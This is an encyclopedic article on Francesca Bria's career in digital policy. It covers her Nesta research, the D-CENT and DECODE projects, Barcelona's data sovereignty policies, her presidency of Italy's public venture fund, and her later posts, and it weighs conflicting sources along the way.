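# The career of Francesca Bria in digital policy

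## How did Francesca Bria come to work on digital policy?

Francesca Bria (born in Rome in 1977) is an Italian innovation economist and adviser on digital policy. According to an official biography, the European Innovation Council's *Francesca Bria*, she was Barcelona's chief digital technology and innovation officer from 2016 to 2019 and then president of Italy's National Innovation Fund, a public venture capital programme. She also initiated EuroStack, a plan to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese technology, and is its lead author. Her page at an EU design initiative, New European Bauhaus' *Francesca Bria*, also lists an honorary professorship at University College London and the presidency of ART-ER, Emilia-Romagna's regional innovation agency.

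Her subject is usually called digital sovereignty, which means the ability of a state, a city or the European Union to decide who builds and runs the digital technology it depends on, and by what rules. People in the field call the layers of that technology the stack. When someone pays for parking through a city's app, for example, the app is the top layer. Beneath it are the records of who parked where, the cloud company's data centre that holds those records, the mobile network, the chips in the phones and servers, and the raw materials in the chips. If a service uses AI, the AI models form another layer just under the app. The city may own the app and still have no say over what the cloud company charges next year.

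### From youth projects to a doctorate

The fullest record of Bria's life before 2016 is *Francesca Bria*, a CV published by her later employer, Barcelona City Council. It starts in 2000 with three years in Amsterdam, where she coordinated projects for the network European Youth for Action. She then spent a year at the Open Society Foundations and two years managing projects in the European Commission's youth programme.

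Bria began working on technology in 2005, in several roles at once. Until 2008 she directed a project on "digital business ecosystems" (shared online environments in which small firms offer and combine services) for companies in Lazio, the region around Rome, and advised the Commission on the same subject. Until 2007 she was also a journalist and presenter at RaiNews24, the news channel of Italian public television. In those years she also trained in journalism at the Lelio Basso foundation and taught internet governance there. The overlapping dates suggest that much of this work was part-time.

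Bria took a master's degree in London in 2008–2009, and her dissertation on user-led open innovation won a prize from Nesta, the foundation that later employed her. From 2009 to 2013 she studied for a doctorate at Imperial College Business School, while also teaching at two other London institutions and advising the province of Rome and the Commission. Her CV does not list a first degree.

Bria took two degrees in London, and her biographies differ on which college awarded the master's and what subject the doctorate was in. The European Innovation Council gives University College London for the master's, while New European Bauhaus' *Francesca Bria bio* (2021) gives "University of London, Birkbeck", a separate college of the same university. Her CV combines the two names as "University College of London, Birkbeck", but it also lists Birkbeck's Department of Management, so the degree was from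 Birkbeck. Someone probably copied the combined name later and left out "Birkbeck". The CV gives the doctorate's subject as Innovation and Entrepreneurship, which was also the name of her research group at Imperial. Vertigo STARTS's *Francesca Bria* gives "Innovation Economics", and the European Innovation Council gives "Innovation Economics and Management".

The thesis supports the CV's version. In *Social media and their impact on organisations*, Bria (2013) asked how organisations use social media to gain social approval assets, management scholars' term for the goodwill that an audience can grant or withhold. She examined the social media strategy of one large technology firm and one social movement organisation, drawing on institutional theory (the study of how shared norms and expectations shape organisations), communications theory and strategy.

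The firm's asset was celebrity, and Bria introduced the term "online celebrity" for a firm's ability to attract public attention and emotional investment through social media. The movement's was legitimacy, the general sense that what an organisation does is proper. Institutional theory usually ties legitimacy to conformity, but Bria found that a movement organisation acquired it through a mix of illegitimate acts, online and offline, that challenged accepted norms and powerful opponents. Two cases can show that this is possible, but not how often it works or how many movements tried it and gained only a bad reputation.

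Very little of Bria's thesis is economics. She described its contributions as being to organisational strategy and institutional theory, and "innovation economist" describes her later jobs better than her doctoral research. The thesis only partly anticipates those jobs. It studies a technology company alongside a protest movement, and she has worked on both subjects ever since. But it treats social media as a tool that organisations use, and doesn't address who owns it. She was already raising that question elsewhere. Her 2015 report for the Commission cites a 2012 text of hers for the view that Europe should develop distributed innovation ecosystems instead of "winner takes all" marketplaces.

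### Nesta and the map of digital social innovation

Bria was a senior project lead in the Innovation Lab at Nesta, a British innovation foundation that does research, makes grants and investments, and supports innovators directly. The UK government set up Nesta in 1998, and it became an independent charity in 2012, with an endowment from the National Lottery, as Bria explains in *Growing a Digital Social Innovation Ecosystem for Europe* (2015). Biographies that call it "the UK Innovation Agency" are slightly out of date. Nesta credits her with a study of digital social innovation and with D-CENT, a project that built tools for citizen participation.

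Sources differ on how long Bria stayed at Nesta. Her CV lists 2013 to 2015, while European Forum Alpbach's *Francesca Bria* lists 2012 to 2015. An OuiShare Fest conference biography from her doctoral years calls her a Nesta Associate, so she may well have started as an outside collaborator and joined the staff in 2013. The end date is also uncertain, because on 31 May 2016 she approved Bria and Lucarelli's *Impact assessment and Sustainability Plan* (2016), a report for which Nesta was responsible. These records support a stay of about four years at most.

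Digital social innovation is the use of digital tools by citizens, charities and public bodies to meet social needs. In the Safecast project, for example, volunteers in Japan built their own Geiger counters after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, using a cheap circuit board with a public design, and pooled millions of radiation readings on an open map. The Commission wanted to know how much digital social innovation was happening in Europe and how policy could support it. Bria was principal investigator and main author of the study, working with researchers from the ESADE business school, the Waag Society in Amsterdam and the French institute IRI.

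In *Digital Social Innovation Second Interim Study report*, Bria, Gascó and colleagues (2014) describe how they found the organisations. They began with more than 250 cases, wrote up 36 in depth, and derived categories from them for type of organisation, technology used and area of society. They then opened a website where organisations could map themselves and their joint projects, and recruited entries through workshops, articles and social media. By the time of the report, they had 640 organisations.

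Even the final report gives more than one total. Its main text lists 1,000 organisations and 630 shared projects as of January 2015. Its summary lists 992 organisations and 6,022 projects, the latter presumably 602 followed by a stray footnote number. Baeck and Bria (2014) give 1,036 organisations and 646 projects in *Digital Social Innovation What it is and what we are doing*. These figures support only approximate totals of about 1,000 organisations and a little over 600 projects.

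The network analysis treated each organisation as a point and each joint project as a line between points. Bria found that 687 of the 930 organisations in this part of the study, or 74 per cent, had no joint projects with any of the others. The other 243 formed clusters, the largest around the Waag Society and others around Nesta and the Manchester festival and lab FutureEverything. The researchers looked for organisations that bridged clusters using betweenness centrality, a measure of how often an organisation lies on the shortest path between two others. The fourteen highest-scoring organisations included all five institutions that carried out the study.

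Bria acknowledges two biases: the survey was only in English, and the partners recruited participants through their own contacts. The partners' central place may therefore largely reflect whom they asked. The isolation is also uncertain, because an organisation that signed up but never entered its projects looks the same as one that has none.

The report's estimate that about 350 more links would join all the isolated organisations into a single European network is also too low. Each new link reduces the number of separate pieces by at most one, so 687 isolated organisations need at least 687 links. With 350, they could be paired off, but the pairs would not be connected to each other.

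The recommendations went to every level of government from the city to the EU:

- fund digital innovation for social purposes, including projects by people outside established institutions;
- let public buyers count social results as well as price;
- support open standards, distributed infrastructure and workshops where people can build things;
- leave room for radical experiments in money, democracy, education and health;
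- extend the network and its skills, above all in Eastern Europe.

A workshop in Brussels in February 2014 also brought together more than 70 practitioners, researchers and officials, who produced over 30 policy ideas. One was a public digital identity for all EU citizens, controlled by the citizens themselves.

The passage closest to Bria's later work warns that power over online services was concentrating in a few companies, none of them European, and puts Google's share of the world search market at nearly 82 per cent. It says that in the most likely future, big, mainly American firms would strengthen their hold "at every layer of the Internet ecosystem". In response, Bria proposed public European infrastructure for networks, services and data. EuroStack makes a similar argument layer by layer, and adds chips and AI. Most of the study's other remedies seem small compared with the problem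 it described, and the interim report had already acknowledged that the alternatives to commercial platforms mainly filled marginal niches.

### D-CENT

D-CENT, short for Decentralised Citizens ENgagement Technologies, was an attempt to build some of those alternatives. Bria coordinated it from the start, and her name is on the slides for a May 2013 meeting with the Commission, *Decentralised Citizens ENgagement Technologies for direct democracy and economic empowerment* (2013). The project ran from October 2013 to mid-2016 and cost €2,543,071, according to ERCIM's *D-CENT*. The contributions listed in CORDIS, the EU's project database, add up to €1,905,000, of which Nesta received about a quarter. D-CENT's partners included the Dutch software foundation Dyne.org, the consultancy ThoughtWorks, the Open University of Catalonia, Forum Virium Helsinki and Iceland's Citizens Foundation.

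D-CENT (2014) set out a plan to work with groups that already had members and established ways of working: the Open Ministry in Finland, where citizens draft bills together; the Better Reykjavik website in Iceland; and 15M, the Spanish protest movement. The tools would be free (or open-source) software, whose code anyone may use, inspect, change and share. They would also be decentralised, so each community could run its own copy and keep its own data while the copies exchanged information through common standards.

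The project launched publicly in March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by American intelligence. Bria promised technology that would leave people "in full control of their data", according to CORDIS's *New initiative launches to decentralize the Internet*. Her promise was an early form of what she later called data sovereignty, which means that people or communities control who may use data about them and for what.

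The project produced new software, improved existing software, and tested tools that other people had made. Bria and Lucarelli counted all three among the project's outputs.

| Tool | What people do with it | D-CENT's part |
|---|---|---|
| Objective8 | Draft policies together | Built it |
| Stonecutter | Log in once for all the tools | Built it |
| Mooncake | Get secure notices of activity | Built it |
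| Helsinki Decisions | Follow the city's decisions on chosen subjects | Built it |
| Freecoin | Run a community currency | Built it |
| Your Priorities | Propose and rank ideas for a city | Upgraded it |
| Agora Voting | Vote online | Upgraded it |
| Consul | Propose and debate policy in Madrid | Tested and analysed it |

According to its description in CORDIS, the project aimed to show how millions of citizens could take part in everyday decisions. Bria and Lucarelli report 8,000 users for Your Priorities and Better Reykjavik, over 3,000 for a first prototype made with an existing tool, DemocracyOS, "thousands" in Barcelona and Madrid, and hundreds in Helsinki. They had no figures on users' age or sex or on how long people stayed, mainly because the platform's privacy protections made such data inaccessible. A drawback of this design is that nobody could check whether the tools reached people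 who didn't already take part in politics. Bria and Lucarelli warn that such tools may strengthen groups that are already strong.

The currency experiment has the weakest evidence. Freecoin was a kit based on Bitcoin's code that let a community start its own blockchain (a ledger shared across many computers) and issue its own money. Nesta explained that members would democratically decide the rules for issuing it. Trials took place in Reykjavik, in Barcelona and on a cooperative farm in Helsinki. One test of success was velocity, the number of times a unit of money changes hands in a period, but the trials started too late to yield meaningful data on it.

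Bria and Lucarelli say they can't credit Freecoin with the falls in unemployment in Reykjavik and Barcelona, but they stress that employment improved in the cities where Freecoin was strongest. Their own table undercuts the suggestion that Freecoin helped. Reykjavik's unemployment rate had already dropped from 10.2 per cent in 2010 to 5.8 per cent in 2013, the year the project began. In Helsinki, which also had a trial, the rate rose from 7.4 to 8.1 per cent between 2014 and 2015.

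In a self-assessment, D-CENT scored 677 out of 1,000 on politics, against an average of 397 for comparable EU projects. Part of the justification was that two of the movements it worked with, Barcelona en Comú and Ahora Madrid, went on to govern their cities, though their election victories can hardly be credited to the tools. There is better evidence that the tools helped to build one of the movements. A study summarised in D-CENT's *Publications* found that DemocracyOS and another tool, Participa, played key roles in building Barcelona en Comú as a coalition, while social networks became central once the campaign began in May 2015. The study was also the project's own, but it examined how members used the software. Barcelona en Comú won the election, and Bria joined the city administration the following year, when the city was already using Decidim, a participation platform that D-CENT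 had helped to develop.

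## What did she do as Barcelona's technology chief, and what came of it?

Bria moved to Barcelona to work for Ada Colau, a housing activist who became mayor in 2015 with no experience of government. Colau inherited a well-known "smart city", one that uses sensors, networks and data to manage services such as traffic, lighting and waste. Earlier city governments had put much of their effort into attracting technology companies. When Cañigueral (2017) asked Bria why she took the job, she praised the new government for seeing that "you cannot have a digital revolution without a democratic revolution". In *Building digital cities from the ground up based around data sovereignty*, Bria (2019) describes the aim as starting from residents' needs and making the technology fit the council's policies.

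### The post

Bria's biographies differ on whether she started the job in 2015 or 2016, but June 2016 is almost certainly right. Barcelona City Council's magazine gives the year as 2016, and a 2017 biography for the Elevate festival gives the month. A city director began reporting to the technology commissioner that June, according to *Joan Batlle*, a page from UCLG, the world association of local governments. Bria was still approving a Nesta report on 31 May. The earlier date may come from her 2019 article, in which she writes that she had worked at the council for four years. That is roughly the length of Colau's first term, and a year longer than Bria's own time in the job.

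Bria's formal title was commissioner for technology and digital innovation. Colau reappointed her on 15 June 2019, the day the mayor's second term began, according to *Decret d'Alcaldia S1/D/2019-1299* (2019), a notice in the city's official gazette, the Gaseta Municipal de Barcelona. By December, Bria's colleagues on an EU project were calling her Barcelona's former technology chief, so she held the post for a little over three years and left within months of her reappointment.

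The council created an office for technology and digital innovation for Bria to lead, she said in GovInsider's *Francesca Bria, Chief Technology and Digital Innovation Officer, Barcelona City Council* (2017). She didn't control the money alone, because in July 2016 Colau gave a commission the job of ranking departments' digital proposals, approving the council's digital transformation plan and allotting staff and funds to it. The manager of the IMI, the city's own IT department, ran the commission's technical committee. The commission had only a coordinating role and no binding powers, according to the Gaseta Municipal de Barcelona (2016). Bria could set a direction but depended on the IMI and the other departments to follow it.

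### Software and contracts

In *Barcelona Digital City 2017*, Bria (2016) presented the city's digital plan for 2017–2020 as a people's roadmap towards technological sovereignty, her term at the time for what people in this field mostly call digital sovereignty. The plan covered the council's technology, support for local companies and social organisations, and ways to give citizens more power. The council would move to free software and to agile development, which means building a service in small steps and testing each one with users.

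The council aimed to put 70 per cent of its software budget into free software by spring 2019. With free software, it could change suppliers without starting again, and other cities could reuse what Barcelona had paid for. Barcelona had already released Sentilo, its free software for collecting sensor readings, before Bria arrived.

The council also wanted to replace Microsoft's email and office programs, which was harder because such a switch requires retraining staff and keeping old files and specialist programs working. The spending target is a poor measure of progress on this, because a council can reach 70 per cent through new projects while most of its employees still use Microsoft Office.

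Bria's best-known measure was a "data sovereignty" clause in city contracts, which requires any company working for the city to hand over the data it gathers while delivering the service, in a machine-readable format. She explains the rule in her section of Nesta's *Common Knowledge*, the final report of the EU project DECODE. *Barcelona's Robin Hood of data* (Lewin, 2018) gives the example of Vodafone, which supplied the city's telecoms and had to accept such a clause. Without one, a supplier can know more about a public service than the council that pays for it, and can use that advantage when the contract comes up for renewal.

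The clause binds only companies that sell to the city. It doesn't cover delivery apps or holiday-rental sites, which aren't city suppliers but may collect far more data about Barcelona's streets and homes. Bria responded that governments should make large platforms share data of public interest, which would take national or EU law.

Bria later returned to the subject as a researcher at University College London. *A new data deal* (Monge, Barns and colleagues), which she wrote with three co-authors, examines the conditions that let Barcelona turn away from courting commercial platforms. A journal version, *Reclaiming data for improved city governance* (Fernandez-Monge, Barns and colleagues, 2024), followed. Bria had run the policy under study, and the research question is based on the assumption that the turn happened, so the work is more useful as an insider's account of how the council changed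 course than as evidence of how much residents gained.

Bria's team set up a Municipal Data Office within Barcelona City Council, under a chief data officer. The council cites Chicago, New York and Boston as models, and London and Paris as more recent ones. Barcelona's office was unusual in aiming to turn municipal data into "data commons", a shared resource with agreed rules on who may use it and how.

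### Decidim

Decidim is a website where residents can propose policies, comment on them, support them and sign up for meetings. Barcelona launched it in February 2016, four months before Bria started the job, to consult residents on the council's plan for the coming term. About 40,000 people took part, and the site collected more than 10,000 proposals. The city's participation department ran the project, and the first version of the site used Consul, the software behind Madrid's participation site.

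Bria deserves only part of the credit for Decidim. She contributed before its launch, through D-CENT, and afterwards as commissioner, when she made free software of this kind official policy. Barcelona still uses Decidim, and by November 2019 more than 100 participation sites ran on the same code, according to DECODE (2019). It has spread further than anything else connected with her time in the city.

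### DECODE

The contract clauses gave data to the city. With DECODE (Decentralised Citizens Owned Data Ecosystem), Bria wanted to give residents control over it. The EU funded the project through its research programme, and 14 partners worked on it for three years (Carey, 2020, *Amsterdam and Barcelona breaking new ground on data*). Bria coordinated the project, and the programmer Jaromil Roio directed the technical work.

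Residents would decide which data to share, with whom and on what terms. CORDIS compares the planned agreements to Creative Commons licences, the standard terms authors use to set out in advance how others may use a text or photo. Bria makes the same comparison in GovInsider's *How Barcelona’s citizens will control the use of their data* and says that local communities and start-ups could build services with the data residents chose to donate.

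The main technical tool was the attribute-based credential, a digital certificate that proves one fact about a person and nothing else. The Barcelona petition pilot is a good example of how it works. Petition sites often ask for a full name and address to check that a signer is eligible, which creates a list of people and their political opinions. DECODE's app avoided that list:

1. A resident shows an organisation that can check, such as the council, that they're entitled to sign.
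2. The organisation issues a credential, and the resident's phone stores it.
3. When the resident signs a petition on Decidim, the app turns the credential into a mathematical proof of eligibility that contains no name or address.
4. The app also computes a tag from the resident's secret key and the petition's own code. Signing the same petition twice gives the same tag, so the system can reject the second signature. A different petition gives a different tag, so nobody can link the two.
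5. The signature goes onto a ledger with copies at several partner organisations, so that no single one can quietly change the count.

Residents could also donate facts such as their age group to BarcelonaNow, a public dashboard that showed only totals. This partly addressed D-CENT's problem of not knowing who was taking part.

The signing function worked, but the ledger was less advanced. In one fact sheet, DECODE calls the pilot the first anonymous petition platform to run on a distributed ledger, but says development of its own ledger had only "started". *Blockchain for smart sustainable cities*, a report from the United Nations initiative U4SSC, also notes that some features came too late to be tested in the pilot.

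Residents were supposed to be able to grant and withdraw access to particular pieces of data whenever they liked. This was central to the idea, but Nesta acknowledges that the technology couldn't do it in any detail during the pilots. DECODE instead drafted a privacy pledge, in which all the partners would promise to respect people's rights over their data, and put it forward for further discussion. Residents therefore still had to trust the organisations, which the software was meant to make unnecessary. DECODE had also deliberately removed the central operator and spread the data across partners, which raised a legal question because European data protection law expects somebody to be responsible for the data.

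Few people used the system. Nesta gives 235 users, which seems to count people who joined the pilot's website, not people who signed anonymously. *Impact and economic sustainability of DECODE Ecosystem and future developments* (Espelt, Fuster and colleagues, 2019) lists 97 proposals, 118 votes and two petitions by October 2019. It also records 76 people at three workshops, 111 at four meet-ups and 11 at a seminar. The people attending changed almost continuously from one meeting to the next, which probably made it harder for the team to build a lasting group of users.

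DECODE had said in 2018 that the pilots must engage large numbers of citizens, and this one failed by that standard. A small trial is still a sensible way to find faults in new cryptography. The project's better defence is that any city using Decidim could now add anonymous signing to its own site, though this doesn't show that other cities wanted it.

DECODE ran three other pilots, one in Barcelona and two in Amsterdam.

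| Pilot | What people could do | Who took part | State in late 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions, Barcelona | Sign without giving their identity | 235 users online, about 200 attendances at meetings | Working in Decidim, with more tests planned |
| Sensors, Barcelona | Share noise and pollution readings anonymously | Over 125 people at workshops, about 25 sensor hosts | Working, but not yet a default option in the sensor kit's own system |
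| Passport Box, Amsterdam | Prove they were over 18 and reveal nothing else | Visitors to two public demonstrations | Prototype |
| GebiedOnline, Amsterdam | Log in to a neighbourhood network with a credential | One neighbourhood | Early testing |

The team learned most about how people think about their data from the sensor pilot. The pilot began with residents who were struggling with noise and had already measured it in an earlier EU project. They put cheap sensors inside and outside their homes, and chose which readings to share and with which group. People were more comfortable sharing data from outdoor sensors than from indoor ones, because a burglar might infer from a quiet spell that nobody was home. Some asked whether they also needed their neighbours' consent, since a microphone on a balcony picks up sound from the flat next door. DECODE's software gave control to the person with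 the sensor, so it offered no good way to handle neighbours' consent.

The team relied on an existing group of people who already cared about noise, data or both, so their willingness to attend six workshops is weak evidence that other residents would do the same. The team tried to involve a wider range of people by choosing sensor hosts from different districts, ages and genders, and the petition team held later events in poorer areas where fewer people had taken part.

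In Amsterdam, a visitor put a passport into a box, which checked its chip against the city's population register. The visitor then scanned a code to load the checked facts onto a phone. DECODE's fact sheet claims that participants could prove their age in bars and clubs, but this is doubtful, because Espelt and colleagues describe only the two demonstrations and a day of internal usability tests, and Nesta calls the pilot a proof of concept.

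The idea nevertheless went further in the Netherlands than in Barcelona. Amsterdam formed a digital identity team and began looking at credentials for its discount pass for people on low incomes. Haarlem, Leiden and Almere were starting to test or introduce similar systems. This progress was partly due to IRMA, the existing Dutch credential app that the neighbourhood network used for its logins.

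### Did the pilots change policy?

DECODE's partners claimed a large influence on policy, but the dates don't support all of it. Nesta writes that the petition pilot's public discussions led Bria to set up the Municipal Data Office. Those discussions opened on 18 October 2018, and the directive that created the office dates from the same year. The directive describes DECODE as an experiment through which the city *will* carry out its ideas. More likely, the council had already settled on data commons and used the pilot to try them out. Bria was both the project's coordinator and the city's technology chief. She also reviewed and approved the evaluation by Espelt and colleagues, who relied partly on scores that the pilots' leaders gave themselves.

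The same problem affects the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, which Amsterdam, Barcelona and New York founded in November 2018 with the support of UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for cities. Members sign a declaration on internet access and digital skills, privacy, accountable algorithms, participation, and open and ethical standards for digital services. Espelt and colleagues say that DECODE's approach and pilots were critical to the new policies behind the coalition. The approach may have been critical, but when the coalition was founded, the petition pilot was a month old and Amsterdam hadn't yet shown its Passport Box to the public.

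More than 60 cities had joined the coalition by the end of 2019, by Bria's count. Signing is voluntary, and the coalition can't punish a city that ignores its declaration. U4SSC calls Barcelona's data clauses the coalition's reference standard, so other cities have a text to copy, but this doesn't show how many have put it into their contracts.

### After Bria

Just before the May 2019 city elections, Calzada and Almirall (2019) asked in *Barcelona’s grassroots-led urban experimentation* whether the data commons policy would survive the vote. The worry was reasonable, because projects like DECODE need steady political support and officials willing to give up some control. Colau kept her post, but Bria soon left, and the policy became less prominent.

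Slides by Donaldson, a later commissioner for digital innovation, give some idea of how the council's focus changed while it kept the data office. He lists the office and the data commons under "background". Under "current situation", he lists the development of AI, an ethical vision and a city administration that acts before people ask, all labelled "technological humanism". Colau lost the mayoralty to the Socialist Jaume Collboni in 2023, so the people who began the programme no longer run the city. The parts that lasted best had become routine work for council staff, like the data office, or had users outside Barcelona, like Decidim.

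### The New Hanse in Hamburg

In 2022, Bria tried to take the data model to Hamburg, where she began leading The New Hanse, a project of the research institute The New Institute and the city government. Barcelona's clauses had not covered companies that sell nothing to the city, such as an e-scooter company that uses public streets and knows where people travel. The project proposed that cities be able to require such companies to share data for public purposes, with a trusted intermediary to handle the data and protect privacy.

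A city can put some of these conditions into the permits it issues, but a general duty to share data requires a law from a higher level of government. The EU's Data Act of 2023 lets public bodies demand data from companies only in cases of exceptional need, such as an emergency. Hamburg was also an easy place to try the model because it had passed a transparency law in 2012 and already ran its own platform for urban data. Success there would be weak evidence that the model could work in a city starting from nothing.

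## What public posts has she held since Barcelona?

When Bria took on the Hamburg project in 2022, she already held two public posts in Italy. She had chaired the company behind the National Innovation Fund since January 2020 and sat on the board of the public broadcaster RAI since July 2021. The company she chaired in Rome could buy shares in technology firms, whereas in Barcelona she had set the terms on which the city bought technology.

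### The National Innovation Fund

The National Innovation Fund is another name for CDP Venture Capital SGR, a company that managed 13 specialised funds by the end of 2023, according to its *Relazione Finanziaria Annuale 2023*. Invitalia, the state agency for attracting investment, owns 30 per cent of the company, and CDP Equity owns the other 70 per cent. CDP Equity is part of Cassa Depositi e Prestiti (CDP), a financial institution in which the economy ministry holds nearly 83 per cent.

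In January 2020, the shareholders of a venture capital firm controlled by CDP appointed Bria president and renamed the firm, according to CDP (2020). The budget law of December 2018 had allowed Invitalia to sell control of the firm to CDP, provided that CDP brought in more money. The sale closed in August 2019.

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in exchange for shares. They profit only if they can later sell the shares for more. One way CDP Venture Capital invests is through direct funds, which buy shares in start-ups. An early programme, Seed per il Sud, offered up to €300,000 each to very young companies in southern Italy. iPressLIVE reported that by the end of summer 2020 the programme had approved 30 companies, 14 of them in Campania, and private investors had added €4.3 million. Bria publicly called the programme a priority for the south's recovery from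 the pandemic.

The company's other funds are "funds of funds", which invest in venture funds run by other managers. Those managers raise more money from other investors and choose the start-ups. The aim is to create new Italian venture capital firms as well as new start-ups, but the state gives up much of its say over where the money goes.

### President and chief executive

The European Innovation Council says Bria "led public venture capital investments" and managed a portfolio. That description fits the job of Enrico Resmini, whom the board appointed chief executive in January 2020, better than hers.

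Under the company's rules, the chief executive and the heads of the funds propose each investment, and the fund's investment committee must then give a non-binding opinion. The board appoints each committee's members, sets up new funds and approves the business plan. Resmini presented the plan for 2020–2022, and the board, chaired by Bria, approved it, according to CDP Venture Capital's *Già operativo il Piano Industriale 2020-2022* (2020).

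Bria therefore shares responsibility with the eight other directors for the kinds of fund the company created and for the checks on them. Resmini and his teams bear more of the responsibility for choosing the start-ups.

### The money

In June 2020 the company had about €1 billion to manage, including about €800 million that investors had formally committed. The total was €2.03 billion at the end of 2022 and €4.16 billion a year later. A new board took over on 4 October 2023, and only €170 million of that year's commitments came afterwards, so the company had nearly €4 billion when Bria left. Its press release that day gives "over €3 billion", perhaps because it leaves out money that hadn't yet reached a working fund.

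Most of this growth came from one government decision. In September 2022 the economic development minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, assigned the company €2 billion by decree, and Italy's EU-backed recovery plan provided another €550 million, according to CDP Venture Capital's *Innovazione, Mise* (2022). The government supplied 82 per cent of the new commitments in 2023. The increase shows that ministers wanted a much bigger public fund and trusted this company to run it, but it is weaker evidence that private investors trusted the company.

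Investing the money took longer. In 2023 CDP Venture Capital invested about €245 million while receiving €2.13 billion in new commitments. Some delay is normal, because venture funds invest over several years and most of the new money became available only between March and June. But the delay left Bria's successors with much of the money to invest. They allocated €528 million in 2024 and approved over €750 million in 2025, according to the company's *Relazione Finanziaria Annuale 2024* and *Relazione Finanziaria Annuale 2025*, respectively.

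By the end of 2023 the company had backed about 700 start-ups, directly or through other funds. Roughly 300 of them came through accelerators, training programmes that usually make small first investments, so the total is a poor guide to how many companies received large sums. The company had sold 12 investments since 2020, for about twice what it had put in. The eight sales in 2023 brought in about three times the investment, so the four earlier ones did worse. Twelve sales are too few to judge a portfolio of this size, especially as the funds run for 10 to 15 years.

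### Deep tech and AI

Bria's biographies stress "deep tech", which means companies built on new science or engineering. CDP Venture Capital's main vehicle for this was a technology transfer fund, which it announced that November (CDP Venture Capital, 2020). The fund works with universities to turn research into companies through five national hubs, in biotechnology, environmental sustainability, food and farming, aerospace, and robotics. In 2023, the company put about €39 million, or 16 per cent of its investment that year, into technology transfer. Its total deep-tech share was higher because other funds also backed such companies.

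AI seems to have been a small part of the portfolio. In a memorandum to the Chamber of Deputies four months after Bria left, CDP Venture Capital (2024) named two of its AI investments among Italy's early successes. It had put about €7.5 million into Axelera AI, a Netherlands-based chip company with an Italian founder, and was the only investor in a €3 million round for Altilia, which automates office processes. It gave these as examples, so its total AI investment may have been larger.

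The memorandum used France as its model for what Italy should do. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, had joined the first two funding rounds of the AI developer Mistral, which together raised about €490 million. CDP Venture Capital was then only starting talks with the government about an AI fund. Under its new management, it later set one up with €500 million.

### How her term ended

CDP Venture Capital's shareholders appointed Anna Lambiase to succeed Bria as president on 4 October 2023, according to the company's *Il nuovo Consiglio di Amministrazione nomina Agostino Scornajenchi Amministratore Delegato* (2023). Several of Bria's biographies say she held the post until 2024. The old board's mandate ran until the approval of the 2022 accounts, and the company says it had expired naturally, so the shareholders didn't dismiss Bria.

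Even so, the handover was slow. The company calls 2023 a year of "transition", in which it kept following the guidelines of the 2020–2022 plan. The new board approved the next plan only in early 2024. Startupbusiness' *CDP Venture Capital again in search of guidance* complains that about a year passed between Resmini's departure and the arrival of his successor, Agostino Scornajenchi. That probably overstates the gap, but the complaint about delay is fair, though it applies more to the shareholders, who appoint the board, than to Bria. In May 2025, long after she had left, two start-up associations were again pressing the shareholders to fill the top posts quickly.

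The industry also worried that the government would take money away from CDP Venture Capital. In October 2023, Italian Tech Alliance's *Importanza di preservare le risorse destinate a CDP Venture Capital* (2023) criticised a plan to move €300 million to a new "Made in Italy" fund as a strategic mistake. The alliance represents venture investors and start-ups, who had an obvious interest in keeping the money where it was, but they evidently thought the company was useful to them.

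### RAI

The centre-left Democratic Party proposed Bria for the board of the broadcaster RAI, and the Chamber of Deputies elected her in July 2021 with 162 votes, Prima Pagina News reported. Parliament elects four of the seven directors, RAI's employees elect one, and the government puts forward the other two. Parties therefore have a large say in who runs RAI, and the press tends to label directors by the party that proposed them, though this doesn't mean Bria was a party member.

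Her clearest recorded vote came in May 2023, when RAI's board appointed Roberto Sergio as chief executive under Giorgia Meloni's right-wing government. Three directors voted in favour, two abstained and only Bria voted against, according to 9colonne's *In the crossfire of criticism, a divided board of directors*. Sergio immediately announced that his director general would be Giampaolo Rossi, who had earlier sat on the board for Meloni's party, Fratelli d'Italia. The vote count alone doesn't show whether Bria objected to Sergio, to Rossi or to the way the government had handled the change.

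Bria's time at RAI ended in autumn 2024. On 26 September parliament elected its four directors for the next board, as ANSA's *Il Parlamento elegge i consiglieri del Cda della Rai* (2024) reported. It re-elected only Alessandro di Majo from the four it had chosen in 2021.

### University College London

Bria became an honorary professor at University College London's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose while she was president of the fund or earlier, since the think tank Bruegel listed the title during her presidency. An honorary professorship recognises an outside expert who contributes to a university's work. It isn't normally salaried, and it doesn't carry the regular teaching and management duties of a chair. Some biographies leave out the word "honorary". The festival of the Italian magazine Internazionale, for example, calls her "professor of innovation".

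The economist Mariana Mazzucato founded the institute. Its central argument is that governments should do more than correct market failures: they should also set public goals, invest early in the technology needed to reach them, and share in the profits when the investment succeeds. A fund that takes shares in start-ups fits this argument better than one that gives grants, because the state gets some of the money back if a company does well. Whether its investments also serve a public goal depends on which companies the fund backs and what conditions it sets.

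### ART-ER

Bria's main public post since Barcelona has been president of ART-ER, in Bologna. She signed the conflict-of-interest form for the job, *Dichiarazione obbligatoria sull'assenza di cause di inconferibilità e di incompatibilità*, on 30 June 2025. ART-ER is a consortium company that works for Emilia-Romagna, not Italy as a whole, and the form describes it as a private-law body under regional control. The European Innovation Council's profile, however, calls it "the Italian Innovation Agency".

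Bria chairs the board of ART-ER, the Emilia-Romagna region's "in-house" company. The region controls ART-ER much as it controls its own departments, so it can give the company work without a public tender. Bria answers to the public shareholders, who supervise ART-ER through a committee. The regional president, Michele de Pascale, named the region's members of that committee in November 2025, according to Regione Emilia-Romagna (2025).

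ART-ER coordinates the Clust-ERs, associations that bring companies and research centres together by industry. They had more than 666 members, 364 of them companies, before the region added new associations for tourism and the urban economy, according to Regione Emilia-Romagna's *I Clust-ER e la loro rete*. This gives ART-ER direct contact with the kind of local manufacturer that might use AI but has no research department.

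Bria's profile also says that she "oversees the regional AI diffusion strategy and the Italian AI Factory". The AI Factory in Bologna is part of an EU programme that gives companies and researchers supercomputer time and technical help. Cineca, the Italian universities' computing consortium, leads it, so "oversees" is probably too strong. ART-ER is better placed to find companies that could use the computers and help those companies decide what to use them for.

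### Advisory roles

Her remaining posts are advisory. The most recent list is in her speaker biography for the re:publica conference in Berlin in May 2026, which also mentions ART-ER, the London professorship and a fellowship at Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation. The European Innovation Council's profile of her is undated, but it mentions ART-ER, so it dates from mid-2025 or later.

| Role | What the body does | Latest listing |
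|---|---|---|
| European Innovation Council, board member | Advises the European Commission on the strategy of its programme for new technology companies | May 2026 |
| Spain's International Council on AI, member | Advises the Spanish government | May 2026 |
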